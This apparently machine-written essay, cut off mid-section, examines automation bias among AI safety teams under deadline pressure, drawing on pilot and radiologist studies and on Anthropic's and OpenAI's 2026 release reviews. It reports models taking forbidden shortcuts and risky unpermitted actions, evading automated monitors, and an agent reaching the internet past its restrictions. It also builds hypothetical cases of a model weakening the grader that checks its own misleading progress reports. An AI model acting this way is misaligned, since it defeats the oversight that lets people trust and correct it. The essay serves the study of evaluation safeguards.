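# Why cautious teams over-trust AI assistants under deadline pressure, and which safeguards hold

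## What over-trust is, and what safety teams now give to AI

Over-trust in an AI system means believing it is more reliable than it is for the task at hand. Psychologists and engineers have studied the problem for decades in cockpits, control rooms and hospitals, where people supervise machines that are nearly always right. It now also concerns AI safety teams, which work inside and outside AI companies to find out what new AI models can do and tend to do. Their tests, called safety evaluations, help a developer decide whether and how to release a model, and the developer publishes the results in a report called a system card. In 2026, AI models do much of the work behind those tests. People have to check that work, and the release date limits how long they can spend on it.

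Research on older machines gives reasons to doubt that members of these teams check AI output carefully, even though they study AI failures for a living. Many of those reasons depend on a difference between what people believe about a machine and what they do with its output.

### Believing and checking

Suppose a team has until Friday to find out whether a new model will sabotage code it is supposed to repair. An AI assistant wrote the script that grades the model's behaviour, ran the tests and summarised two thousand transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote and did. A researcher over-trusts the assistant if she thinks its summaries miss nothing when they miss one bad episode in twenty. She over-relies on it if she copies a wrong summary into the system card when checking the transcripts properly would have revealed the error.

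Over-trust is a belief, whereas over-reliance is a behaviour. Some writers use the words as synonyms, including Romeo and Conti (2025) in their review of 35 studies, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*. But the definition of trust they take from the automation researchers Lee and See points to the difference: trust is "the attitude that an (automated) agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to it.

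Over-trust is an attitude and over-reliance is a behaviour, and either can occur without the other. A researcher can know that the summaries miss one bad episode in twenty and still over-rely on them by sending one off unread late on Thursday. Her colleague may wrongly think the summaries are flawless, but his belief does no damage because the team's rules require him to read a hundred transcripts anyway.

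The time that reviews take explains much of this. Suppose one in fifty of the assistant's scripts contains a serious fault and a proper review takes twenty minutes. A reviewer then spends nearly seventeen hours for each fault she finds. She can know the fault rate and still find any single review hard to justify two days before a release, because the review takes up her time now, while a missed fault does its harm later, often to somebody else.

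In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) directly tested the effect of extra effort. They had 2,784 people in the United States read carbon dioxide figures from tables in company reports and review suggested answers labelled as coming from an AI system. Some participants had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. This small extra step led them to correct less and accept more of the wrong suggestions. Bonus pay for accuracy made no consistent difference.

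Belief mattered in this experiment too. Participants' attitude to AI, measured a week earlier with six questions, predicted their performance better than anything else the researchers recorded, and sceptics caught more errors. That is some comfort for a safety team, but these were crowdworkers on a short task of ten items, and general wariness of automation may not be the same as professional knowledge of how models fail. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments up to that point and found that experts as well as novices followed imperfect machine advice. They concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent this.

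*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper about AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, argues that guidelines and on-screen notices tell users to double-check the output, but the tools give them almost no way to do it.

### How checks fail

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. On the made-up team, a researcher who wants to know whether the model ever deleted a test file asks the assistant instead of searching the logs. This habit leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice. For example, the assistant labels forty sound runs as crashed, and the researcher drops them from the results. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, the assistant's literature review leaves out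 the one paper that showed the test to be invalid, and the team keeps using the test. Omission errors are probably harder to find afterwards, because there is no action for a later reader to question.

Complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its real failure rate warrants. If a team reads one transcript in ten during the first week and one in a hundred by the fourth, and the only thing that changed was a run of clean results, the team has grown complacent. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, complacency appears when other tasks compete with the machine for a person's attention, and simple practice does not prevent it. They treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping effects that both centre on attention, which is why a crowded week before a release ought to matter. A good AI research assistant is usually right and its output takes a lot of work to verify. In the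 studies that Romeo and Conti draw on, both conditions make the problem worse, the first because accuracy increases trust.

Reviewers are also prone to anchoring, the pull of the first answer they see. A reviewer who reads the assistant's grade of 2 out of 10 for harmfulness before she opens the transcript may settle on 3, when she would have given 6 on her own. An independent checker avoids this by forming a judgement before seeing the assistant's answer. Adding more reviewers does not have the same effect if they all saw the assistant's grade. Beck and colleagues point out that when the same suggestions influenced every reviewer, their agreement can make work look better than it is.

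People who supervise AI agents can also develop what Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. The agents pause to ask for permission, and after approving many requests, users no longer pay close attention to each one.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest official summary of the subject. More than a hundred experts guided its writing, including nominees of over thirty countries and international organisations. The report defines automation bias as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. According to the report, older studies of aviation and monitoring tasks found that people made omission errors and acted on wrong advice, and there is now evidence of the same bias in work with AI, including medical diagnosis. In one writing experiment, a chatbot's suggestions shifted both the opinions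 in the text and the writer's own. People show the bias when they overlook signs of error or assume the machine's judgement is better than theirs, and a liking for mental shortcuts strongly predicts it. The main recent example the report cites is the experiment by Beck and colleagues.

Bengio and colleagues are cautious about remedies. They list greater personal accountability for decisions, systems designed to keep users mentally engaged, and "reliance drills", in which an organisation periodically tests whether its staff rely too much on AI. How well such measures work depends heavily on the setting, and a measure that makes people work without AI also gives up its benefits. Researchers have little access to records of real use and few long-term studies. Some fear that weakened judgement could undermine human oversight of AI in critical sectors, but Bengio and colleagues call this highly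 speculative for now.

### Rejecting good advice

A team that ignored its assistant would avoid over-reliance, but it would often do worse. If the assistant misgrades 50 of 1,000 transcripts and tired staff would misgrade 80 by hand, the team makes 30 fewer errors by accepting the assistant's grades. If it also finds and corrects 40 of the assistant's 50 errors, only 10 remain.

Researchers call needless rejection of AI advice disuse, under-reliance or algorithm aversion. Beck and colleagues use "overcorrection" for changing a suggestion that was right. They cite earlier work in which people turned away from an algorithm after seeing it err, even though it outperformed human judges overall. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which people who overestimated their own skill also made too little use of good machine advice. On a safety team, the typical case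 would be a researcher who dismisses a correct warning about a bug in the evaluation because it came from an AI assistant.

Such refusals can have serious consequences. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives an example from software. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed past incidents on its public chat service and found that an automated review by Claude would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them before they reached users. Skilled human engineers had missed those bugs.

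The aim is correct reliance, which means accepting output that is right and overriding output that is wrong, case by case. Trust calibration, the match between how much people trust a system and how reliable it is, also has to be specific to the task. A researcher with well-calibrated trust might let the assistant rerun a fixed test unsupervised but never let it decide alone whether a transcript shows deception. It is hard to tell from a team's records whether it relies on AI correctly. *Autonomous Research Agents* notes that if a log contains only acceptances and rejections, reviewers cannot tell a considered approval from one given without thought.

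### The work, and the date it is due

The broadest figures on how much work these teams give to AI cover whole companies. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) report, based on company statements, that AI writes at least three quarters of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They also cite Anthropic's estimate that by August 2026 Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development. Claude leads a task when it completes most of the work from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. They observe that this definition doesn't require the person to understand the work.

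The evidence for safety work is more piecemeal, but it covers nearly every stage. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* describes in general terms how the newest models are taking over the code, the training environments and the running of evaluations. Researchers also use AI for analysis. In some of the sessions that Anthropic studied in early 2026, they worked with Claude to find out why a model had scored poorly on a benchmark. Some experiments no longer need a person at each step. Automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents that propose and run alignment experiments, have produced remedies for Anthropic across ten kinds of alignment failure.

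Reading transcripts used to be a human job. For its main broad test of a model's conduct, Anthropic now has one AI model play out scenarios with the model under test and a separate AI model score what happens. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the method, reports 2,300 sessions per model, drawn from about 1,150 scenarios written by people and scored on roughly thirty kinds of behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes the results of such an audit, a discussion of its possible blind spots, and a section titled "Claude's review of this assessment".

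Reviewers also learn from the assistant whose work they check. In a survey of its engineers and researchers published in December 2025, Anthropic found that they used Claude most often to fix errors in code and to understand the company's existing code. A reviewer who learned from Claude what a program does is poorly placed to judge Claude's changes to it independently. The final assessment of a model also still depends a good deal on human judgement. Claude Opus 4.6 was too capable for most of the autonomy tests to be informative, and the outside evaluator METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

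Some of this delegation is deliberate policy. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher quoted in Transformer, is hopeful that the field can build a model "that we trust more than ourselves" to do alignment research well. Deferring to such a model might be correct reliance, but people would still need a way to know that they had built one.

The time for checking is short, as the dates in the system card roughly show. The training data for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 run to June 2026, and the card appeared on 1 September. Most of its evaluations used the final versions, so that testing, which covered seven areas and produced more than two hundred pages of results, must have taken three months at most. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. Outside evaluators examined various versions along the way, and they have to report before the launch because their findings feed into the decision to launch. Bodkin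 and colleagues describe one stricter proposal, a standard that would give outside auditors deep access for months.

The pressure to meet a release date comes from competitors. Bengio and colleagues write that a company that delays a model for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. Governments that see AI as a matter of national strategy face a similar trade-off in competing with each other.

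When AI writes the code and runs the experiments, a manager who needs to save a week has little to cut except the checking. Anthropic says these tasks now take almost no human time, and it expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot keep up with what Claude produces.

### What nobody has measured

Direct measurements of how well safety teams check AI output are scarce. Bodkin and colleagues reviewed the figures that Anthropic and OpenAI publish about their own automated research, such as productivity, task success and how often staff intervene, and found none that measures whether staff understand the work. The intervention rate comes closest, but it is ambiguous. Anthropic reports that its staff have corrected or taken over from Claude less and less often for a year, and presents this as evidence that Claude's code works. The code may well work, but the rate would also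 fall if staff had stopped checking it. Anthropic's related success rate has a similar weakness. A Claude model counts a session as successful if the agent clearly finished the task without needing correction, so a session with a fault that both the user and the scoring model missed could count as a success.

The other evidence is testimony. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, whom Bodkin and colleagues quote, wrote in 2026 that staff increasingly depend on the models "even to perceive the world". This is a striking statement from an insider, but it doesn't measure how many errors get through.

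Most of the usable evidence therefore comes from pilots, doctors, lawyers, software engineers, spaceflight managers and airport screeners. These are analogies, so each one needs an argument for why it applies. But the basic conditions do recur in safety work, where the machine is usually right, its supervisor has other things to do, and checking takes effort. Safety researchers also have some advantages, since they can usually rerun a test and, unlike pilots, don't have to fly an aircraft while they do it.

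Safety researchers are also worse off than pilots in other ways. A pilot who doubts one instrument can often check another, but a researcher deciding whether a transcript shows deception may have nothing comparable to check, and a wrong verdict may never be discovered. The researcher's assistant can also be the model under test, which has no parallel in a cockpit. Anthropic's staff, for example, used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug its own evaluation.

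## A release evaluation debugged by the model under test: Claude Opus 4.6

Short of time, Anthropic's staff used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively, through the company's programming tool Claude Code, to debug the software that runs and grades the model's own tests. They also used it to analyse results and fix problems. Anthropic disclosed this in a single paragraph, headed "On evaluation integrity under time pressure", in the system card it released with the model in February 2026.

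Anthropic warned that as models improve and schedules stay tight, "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand", or rely on a model for work that affects whether a test can be trusted. Anthropic is well placed to see such over-reliance, though it phrased the warning as a forecast. The paragraph containing the warning includes no figures on Opus 4.6 itself, such as how many changes the model made, and no information on who read them or whether any were wrong.

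Anthropic was most concerned that a misaligned model, meaning one with aims its developers did not intend, could tamper with the software used to evaluate it. The company judged this risk small for Opus 4.6 because it considered its current training practices unlikely to produce a model with dangerous and coherent misaligned goals, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in this one. It said it was monitoring the problem and working on remedies, which it did not describe.

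### What the tests had to decide

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties the protections around a model to the model's abilities. The hardest threshold to judge for Opus 4.6 was AI R&D-4, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic worries that models that can do AI research on their own might speed up progress until the company's methods of assessing risk no longer work.

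Anthropic had planned to settle the question with benchmark tasks, reasoning that a model that fails them can't be a competent junior researcher. Opus 4.6 passed most of them. It scored 0.61 on a set of scaled-down research projects, just above the threshold of 0.60. In another task, it made the training code for a small language model run 34 times faster, compared with four times for the expert's reference solution. It fell short on writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, passing 66% of the complex tests against a threshold of 90%. Anthropic concluded that most of these tasks no longer gave useful evidence and said it would probably drop them.

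The remaining evidence was a survey of sixteen technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether, within three months and with better tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher in their own area. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Some of those last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. Its final count was none out of sixteen, but it still called the argument "more tenuous than for any previous model".

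The decision then went through internal review. The teams that tested the model wrote a report on its capabilities, and a separate group called Alignment Stress Testing criticised it, which gave the company a second opinion from people who had not run the tests. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive received both documents and made the decision. In its account of the process, Anthropic mentions a review of the report but not of the code behind it. A critic who reads only the report can challenge its reasoning but cannot see that a grading script was broken.

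Because the margin was so unclear, Anthropic also prepared a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, much as it would have had to if the model had crossed the threshold. It published the report on 10 February, after the launch.

### METR's review of the survey

METR began its official review of Anthropic's reasoning on 6 March, about a month after the release, and published it in May. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers a companion document to the system card. In that document, Anthropic used the same survey to argue that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low.

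Much of METR's criticism concerns the survey's design. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 2% and someone who put it at 45% would have ticked the same box, so even sixteen such answers could not establish that the risk was very low. The wording may also have influenced people. The form opened with a statement that staff answers were a main input on ruling the safety level out or in, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see".

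METR also objected that Anthropic held follow-up conversations only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. It had read summaries of these conversations and saw no reason to think anyone had applied strong pressure, but it thought people might find it harder to give an alarming answer in conversation than on a form. If two of the eleven reassuring respondents had also misunderstood the question, the selective follow-up would not have revealed it.

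One of the five never directly answered the question. In its original review, METR criticised Anthropic for counting this missing response as a negative one. The accurate count after the follow-up was fifteen people who put the chance below 50% and one who did not say. Anthropic was expected to correct this, and METR's updated review assumes the correction.

METR objected to the overall argument because it dealt only with full automation. An AI system could do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyse the results while people still chose the research direction. Such a system would fall short of the threshold but could still speed up AI development enough to cause the harm Anthropic was worried about.

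Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed based on the original Risk Report alone, but it was persuaded by its own testing and by months of public use without any credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a field of research. A team deciding whether to release a model can commission outside tests, but it won't have months of public use to go on. Anthropic seems to have reached the right conclusion using a check too weak to reliably catch a mistake.

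The review was also limited because METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions and let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way. METR wants future agreements to cover only redactions.

Over-trust in Claude would probably have pushed this survey towards caution, since a researcher who overrates the model is more likely to think it could replace a colleague. In the evaluation code, over-trust reduces caution because it makes people more likely to accept Claude's fixes without reading them.

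### Two ways a bad fix could pass

Suppose an evaluation has forty hacking tasks, and the team will treat the model as dangerous if it solves twenty or more. The grading script keeps crashing on long runs. Late on Wednesday, a researcher asks the model to stop the crashes, and it adds a few lines that catch any error and record a score of zero. The script now finishes, but it gives zero to every solution whose log is too long for the grader to read, and the hardest tasks have the longest logs. The model solved 23 tasks, but the report shows 16. Since the crashes have stopped, as the researcher asked, she sees no error that would prompt her to check the script again.

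A human programmer in a hurry could easily have written this innocent bug. It matters more in a safety evaluation than in most software because it makes the model look safer. The team might have gone back to the transcripts if the score had been 35, but has little reason to when it is 16.

Running a test many times helps only with some faults. Anthropic ran each of its automated research evaluations thirty times and in most cases reported the best result, so a few crashed runs would not change the reported figure. Repetition does not correct a fault that affects every run in the same way, like the one in the example.

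Anthropic ran a new analysis with Claude that compared models across the automated research evaluations. It found several weaknesses in the Opus 4.6 tests that could affect scores, including grading failures. Anthropic believed these did not change the overall picture, partly because it no longer used these tests to decide whether the model had crossed the research threshold. That defence is fair for this release, but it depends on the tests having already stopped being useful.

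When a decision depends on a score, a small fault in the test can change the outcome. Opus 4.6 scored 0.79 on one of two long virology tasks. A score above 0.80 would have counted as a sign that the model needed the protections of AI Safety Level 3, and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had scored 0.845. The difference had no practical effect because Opus 4.6 had those protections anyway. But a drop of that size could come from chance, a real change in the model or a fault in the test, and a reader can't tell which from the score alone.

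Differences in test conditions can also shift a result, even without a bug. In a trial of whether Claude helps experts plan how to reconstruct a virus, participants with Opus 4.6 averaged 0.52 and those with Opus 4.5 averaged 0.61. The Opus 4.6 group had three days, while the earlier group had four. Anthropic acknowledged that the shorter time might explain some of the difference, and readers could not have allowed for it if nobody had noticed and recorded it.

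A fix can also reflect the habits of the model that wrote it. Suppose another test looks for misleading progress reports, in which a model claims to have finished half-finished work. A second AI model grades the transcripts and flags 6% of them. The researcher finds some of the flags unfair and asks the model under test to improve the grading instructions. It rewrites them to excuse "reasonable summaries of partial progress", which is how it tends to write up its own unfinished work. The rate falls to 2%, and the remaining flags all look justified, so the change looks like an improvement.

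A model might make that edit to hide something, or merely out of habit. Anthropic's reply that it found no coherent misaligned goals is a good answer to the first possibility, because a model without hidden aims is unlikely to plan sabotage across many files, which would be the worst case. The reply is a weaker answer to concerns about habit. In two parts of a test on speeding up low-level code, Opus 4.6 consistently used solutions that the instructions forbade. Anthropic also found that it sometimes took risky actions without asking permission. Neither habit is a coherent goal, but both are unwelcome in a tool that edits evaluation software.

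The reply is also partly circular. Part of the evidence that the model had no such goals came from Anthropic's own alignment tests, and the paragraph does not specify which evaluations the model helped to debug. If the alignment tests were among them, some of that evidence came from software the model had worked on. Outside testing by the UK AI Security Institute is less exposed to this problem. Apollo Research, another outside tester, gave no formal assessment. In preliminary testing, it saw high levels of awareness of being evaluated in the model, and it judged that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Anthropic also found that Opus 4.6 had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without alerting automated monitors, so a lack of evidence for such goals is somewhat less reassuring.

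The reply does not address accidental bugs. The grading script in the first example would have been just as wrong even if Anthropic could have proved that the model's intentions were perfect.

### The case for letting the model help

The evaluation would still have been flawed if the team had refused the model's help. The bugs existed before the model worked on them, and an unfixed bug can lower a dangerous-capability score as easily as a bad fix can. Tired staff with the same deadline would have made their own mistakes, or left bugs unfixed because they had no time to trace them.

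Opus 4.6 was also good at this kind of work. Anthropic reports its results on OpenRCA, a set of 335 real software failures in which a model must identify what went wrong, where and when. Opus 4.6 fully identified the cause in 117 cases and Opus 4.5 in 90. A team that wanted its company's best available debugger therefore had reason to choose the new model, but also to check its output, since it had failed to fully diagnose about two thirds of the cases.

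Models can also help check evaluations. Claude's analysis of the research evaluations caught the forbidden solutions described above, a fault that staff had found in the previous model by reading transcripts. Anthropic plans to use Claude more widely to monitor its evaluations. The result is encouraging, but people already knew about this fault, and the result doesn't show how many unknown faults the analysis missed.

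The stronger criticism is therefore about which model did the work and who read it afterwards. Anthropic could have kept Opus 4.6 away from its own graders and given those repairs to Opus 4.5, which did about as well on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of fixing software (80.9%, against 80.8% for Opus 4.6). Opus 4.5 would have been slower to diagnose some of the harder failures, but it would not have been repairing its own evaluation. Even so, two models from the same company may well share tendencies.

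Changing the model would not help with accidental bugs. To catch those, someone has to test the grader on work whose correct score is already known. In the hacking example, a long solution that staff knew was right would have scored zero, making the fault obvious within minutes. This test takes much less time than reading every line of code, so teams may still do it in the week before a release. It works only if the known cases resemble the ones that go wrong. In this example, a short solution would have passed without revealing the fault.

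### The filter that was off for eleven months

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, contained a plainer example of a safeguard that had failed without anyone noticing. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company had left the filters off for eleven months of exchanges with its contractors. The filters are classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations for help with biological weapons.

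After disclosing the gap, Anthropic retroactively downgraded part of an earlier safety judgement, its verdict on known chemical and biological weapons, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the blog ai.rud.is. The company now thinks the risk was higher than it believed in February.

A mistake of this kind can happen without a misaligned model, or even an AI assistant. It resembles complacency about a safeguard more than over-trust in an AI's work. But it has something in common with the broken grading script, because a filter that is off raises no alarms, and someone looking only at the number of alarms might conclude that there was nothing to catch. If a company can miss that for eleven months, it is hard to assume that it would notice a subtle fault in evaluation code within a few weeks.

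The August report also returned to automated research. Anthropic kept its rating of the risk at "low", but ai.rud.is thought the company seemed noticeably less confident in it, because models now score so near the top of its best task-based tests that the results reveal little about how much further their abilities go. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers its research significantly faster with AI, though not yet twice as fast. An estimate of speed addresses METR's concern about acceleration more directly than a question about replacing junior staff does, but it still relies a good deal on the judgement of people who work with Claude every day. Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

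In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz credited Anthropic for its candour and called the document a moderately positive update, provided that the company was not leaving out the worst. He had expected mistakes at least this bad but had not expected the company to reveal them all. Anthropic deserves the same credit for the paragraph about Opus 4.6, because without it outsiders would have had little reason to ask who debugged the tests.

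### Pauses and release reviews at OpenAI

OpenAI's decisions in the second half of 2026 are more directly relevant to the shortage of time. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explained why the company was slowing down. Its agents had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during an evaluation, and early evidence suggested that a forthcoming model might reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking ability. For two weeks, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

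A fixed pause helps only if it is long enough for the necessary checks. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, similarly argued that laboratories should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which quotes her, adds that nothing guarantees they will, and that whether they do will depend partly on market pressure. Several of OpenAI's senior safety staff had recently left.

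The next pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training found a gap in the network restrictions and reached the public internet. OpenAI had written a safety case for this work, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a risk is acceptable, as used in the aviation and nuclear industries. In a statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it had assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The company stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

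Because the assumption had been written down, staff could see which conclusion had lost its support when it failed. A safety case for Opus 4.6 would have had to include the assumption that the model's repairs to its own tests were sound, and somebody would have had to produce evidence for it. OpenAI now thinks that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. But in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or nuclear power.

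OpenAI published those guidelines on 28 September and delayed a release the same day. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns, and that the company's annual developer conference was due to open the next day. So internal objections can hold back a model even when the timing is very awkward. But political pressure on the industry was unusually high that week, with executives due at the White House, which may have made the delay easier to accept.

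In November the company set out a more permanent arrangement in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. The earlier review can catch problems while there is still time to fix them. Both reviews have the same weakness as Anthropic's internal one if the reviewers only read a report without testing the software behind it.

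*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks in 2026 while it built a new monitoring classifier. Most of the training has resumed, but some environments will stay closed until people have reviewed them by hand. Anthropic let this work wait for reviewers, whereas it had feared that evaluation code would not wait for them when time ran short.

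## Experienced pilots and doctors who followed wrong machine advice

Holding work back for human reviewers, as Anthropic did with some of its training environments, helps only if the reviewers notice what is wrong. Safety researchers may miss problems even though they are specialists who know that models fail. Airline pilots in the 1990s also knew that cockpit computers fail, yet in one simulator study nearly all of them acted on a false alarm. Doctors have since made similar mistakes with AI.

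### A false engine fire

For the simulator study *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues recruited professional pilots of "glass cockpits", where computer screens have replaced most of the dials. During the simulated flights, the automation sometimes missed a problem or reported one that did not exist.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. During the flight, the engine warning system falsely reported a fire. Researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that a real fire would show up on five other indicators, but virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the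 engine running.

On the questionnaire, the pilots themselves rejected the argument that shutting down the engine might be a sensible precaution because a real fire can kill everyone on board and a 747 can fly on three engines. They knew the right rule but did not apply it, so this is a case of over-reliance with little sign of over-trust. Aviation Today suggests that self-doubt may also have played a part. A pilot who has not been following the instruments closely may assume that he has missed something rather than that the computer is wrong.

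Some pilots also remembered signs of fire that the simulator had never shown. Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu (2012), in *Addressing the Challenges in NextGen Decision Making*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, call this "phantom memory". They attribute it to a false sense of coherence, in which people see what they expect to see. So when a team asks its reviewers to state what they checked, a reviewer could answer in good faith and be wrong about what she saw.

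The fire alarm alone cannot show what pilots would have done without a computer, because that requires a comparison group. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment that had one. Eighty students performed a simplified flying task in which they tracked a target, followed their position on a map and watched four gauges. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers told this half that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always correct. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

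Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not flag, compared with 3% for students without an aid. The aided students also followed the wrong instructions 65% of the time, although the correct readings were on the same screen, and almost a quarter followed all six.

These students over-relied on the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy. It gave correct instructions 94% of the time, but their average estimate was 82%. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

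Even so, the aid helped overall in this experiment. Students who used it responded correctly to an average of 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. They did better than the unaided students when the aid was right, but much worse when it was not.

Skitka then tried several remedies on another 144 students. Some heard that they *could* check the aid's instructions and others that they *must*. For half of the participants, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with every instruction. The stricter wording, the prompt and the addition of a second crew member each failed to reduce errors. But students who learned about omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 after the ordinary briefing. They still missed just as many unannounced events as everyone else.

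This result slightly weakens Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training cannot prevent automation bias. Explaining the specific errors to the students reduced one of those errors by about a third, though they still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions. A general order to double-check had no measurable effect.

### How attention moves away

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that people doing several tasks at once miss more of an automated system's failures when its reliability is constant than when it varies. Volunteers in a simple flight simulation tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated system handled the engine. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between high and low for others. After about twenty minutes, the first group was catching far fewer failures than the second. When engine monitoring was their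 only task, people caught failures very well under both arrangements.

Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* incorporates findings like these into a model of attention based on competition between tasks. Suppose a researcher has to check an assistant's transcript summaries while she writes part of a system card. The summaries keep arriving even if she doesn't read them carefully, but the writing progresses only while she works on it, so her attention moves to the writing. How far it moves depends on her workload, the assistant's record and her own disposition. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, reviews an experiment in which 40 students completed a questionnaire on their attitudes to automation. Those whose answers suggested a greater tendency to complacency did worse at both monitoring an automated system and performing a tracking task by hand.

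Once attention has moved, wrong output can get through in different ways. The researcher may stop opening the transcripts. She may open one, notice that it contradicts the summary, and decide the summary is probably right. Or she may look at the contradictory passage without taking it in. This last failure would be hard to detect afterwards, because the team's records would show that she opened the file and spent time on it.

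Experience then reinforces the habit. A summary she skims usually turns out as well as one she checks, so she gives the next one a little less attention. Noticing an error pushes her back towards checking, and experiments suggest that one noticed failure has a stronger effect than a run of good results. But an error she misses looks to her like another good result. The habit weakens only when somebody catches an error, which becomes less likely as the habit grows and fewer people check.

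Simple practice does not break this cycle because people practising with a reliable machine rarely see it fail. Instructions have a similar weakness. The pilots already knew that one message could not confirm a fire, and reminding them would not have changed what they were paying attention to when the message appeared.

Incidents on real flights fit the model. Gawron cites an analysis of 143 reports that US aviation staff filed between 1986 and 1992. The biggest problem was failure to monitor, and the most frequent reason for it was distraction by another task, ahead of over-reliance on the automation. In the best-known accident of this type, near Miami in December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet were trying to work out why a landing-gear light had not come on and did not notice that the autopilot was no longer holding their altitude.

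### Why better machines fail less visibly

The same cycle explains why rare failures are harder to catch than common ones. Suppose a reviewer carefully checks 100 of an assistant's outputs each week. If one output in twenty is wrong, she finds about five errors a week, which remind her why she checks. If one in a thousand is wrong, she finds about one every ten weeks, and checking can seem like a waste of time in the weeks between.

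She will also struggle to notice if the assistant gets worse. Say the error rate quadruples, from one in 1,000 to one in 250. Even if she checks 400 outputs in a month and catches every error in them, she has about a one in five chance of finding none. Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu note that automated systems can also fail abruptly and unpredictably, and that the only visible clue may be as small as a misplaced decimal point.

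A more reliable assistant can still be safer, even if its reviewer becomes complacent. Suppose an assistant produces 10,000 outputs and is wrong 5% of the time. A wary reviewer who catches four in five of those errors lets 100 through. If a better assistant is wrong only 0.1% of the time, a complacent reviewer who catches one error in ten lets nine through. The second team is far safer if all errors are equally bad. In a safety evaluation, however, a single transcript in which a model hides what it is doing may matter more than hundreds of small grading mistakes. If the better assistant misjudges that transcript, its reviewer has a 90% chance of missing the error.

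### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Pilots must divide their attention among several tasks, while a radiologist reading a mammogram can concentrate on one image and has spent years learning to judge such images independently. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested whether this focus and experience protect radiologists from bad advice.

Researchers asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each one a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers chose a suggested category for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the next forty, twelve were wrong.

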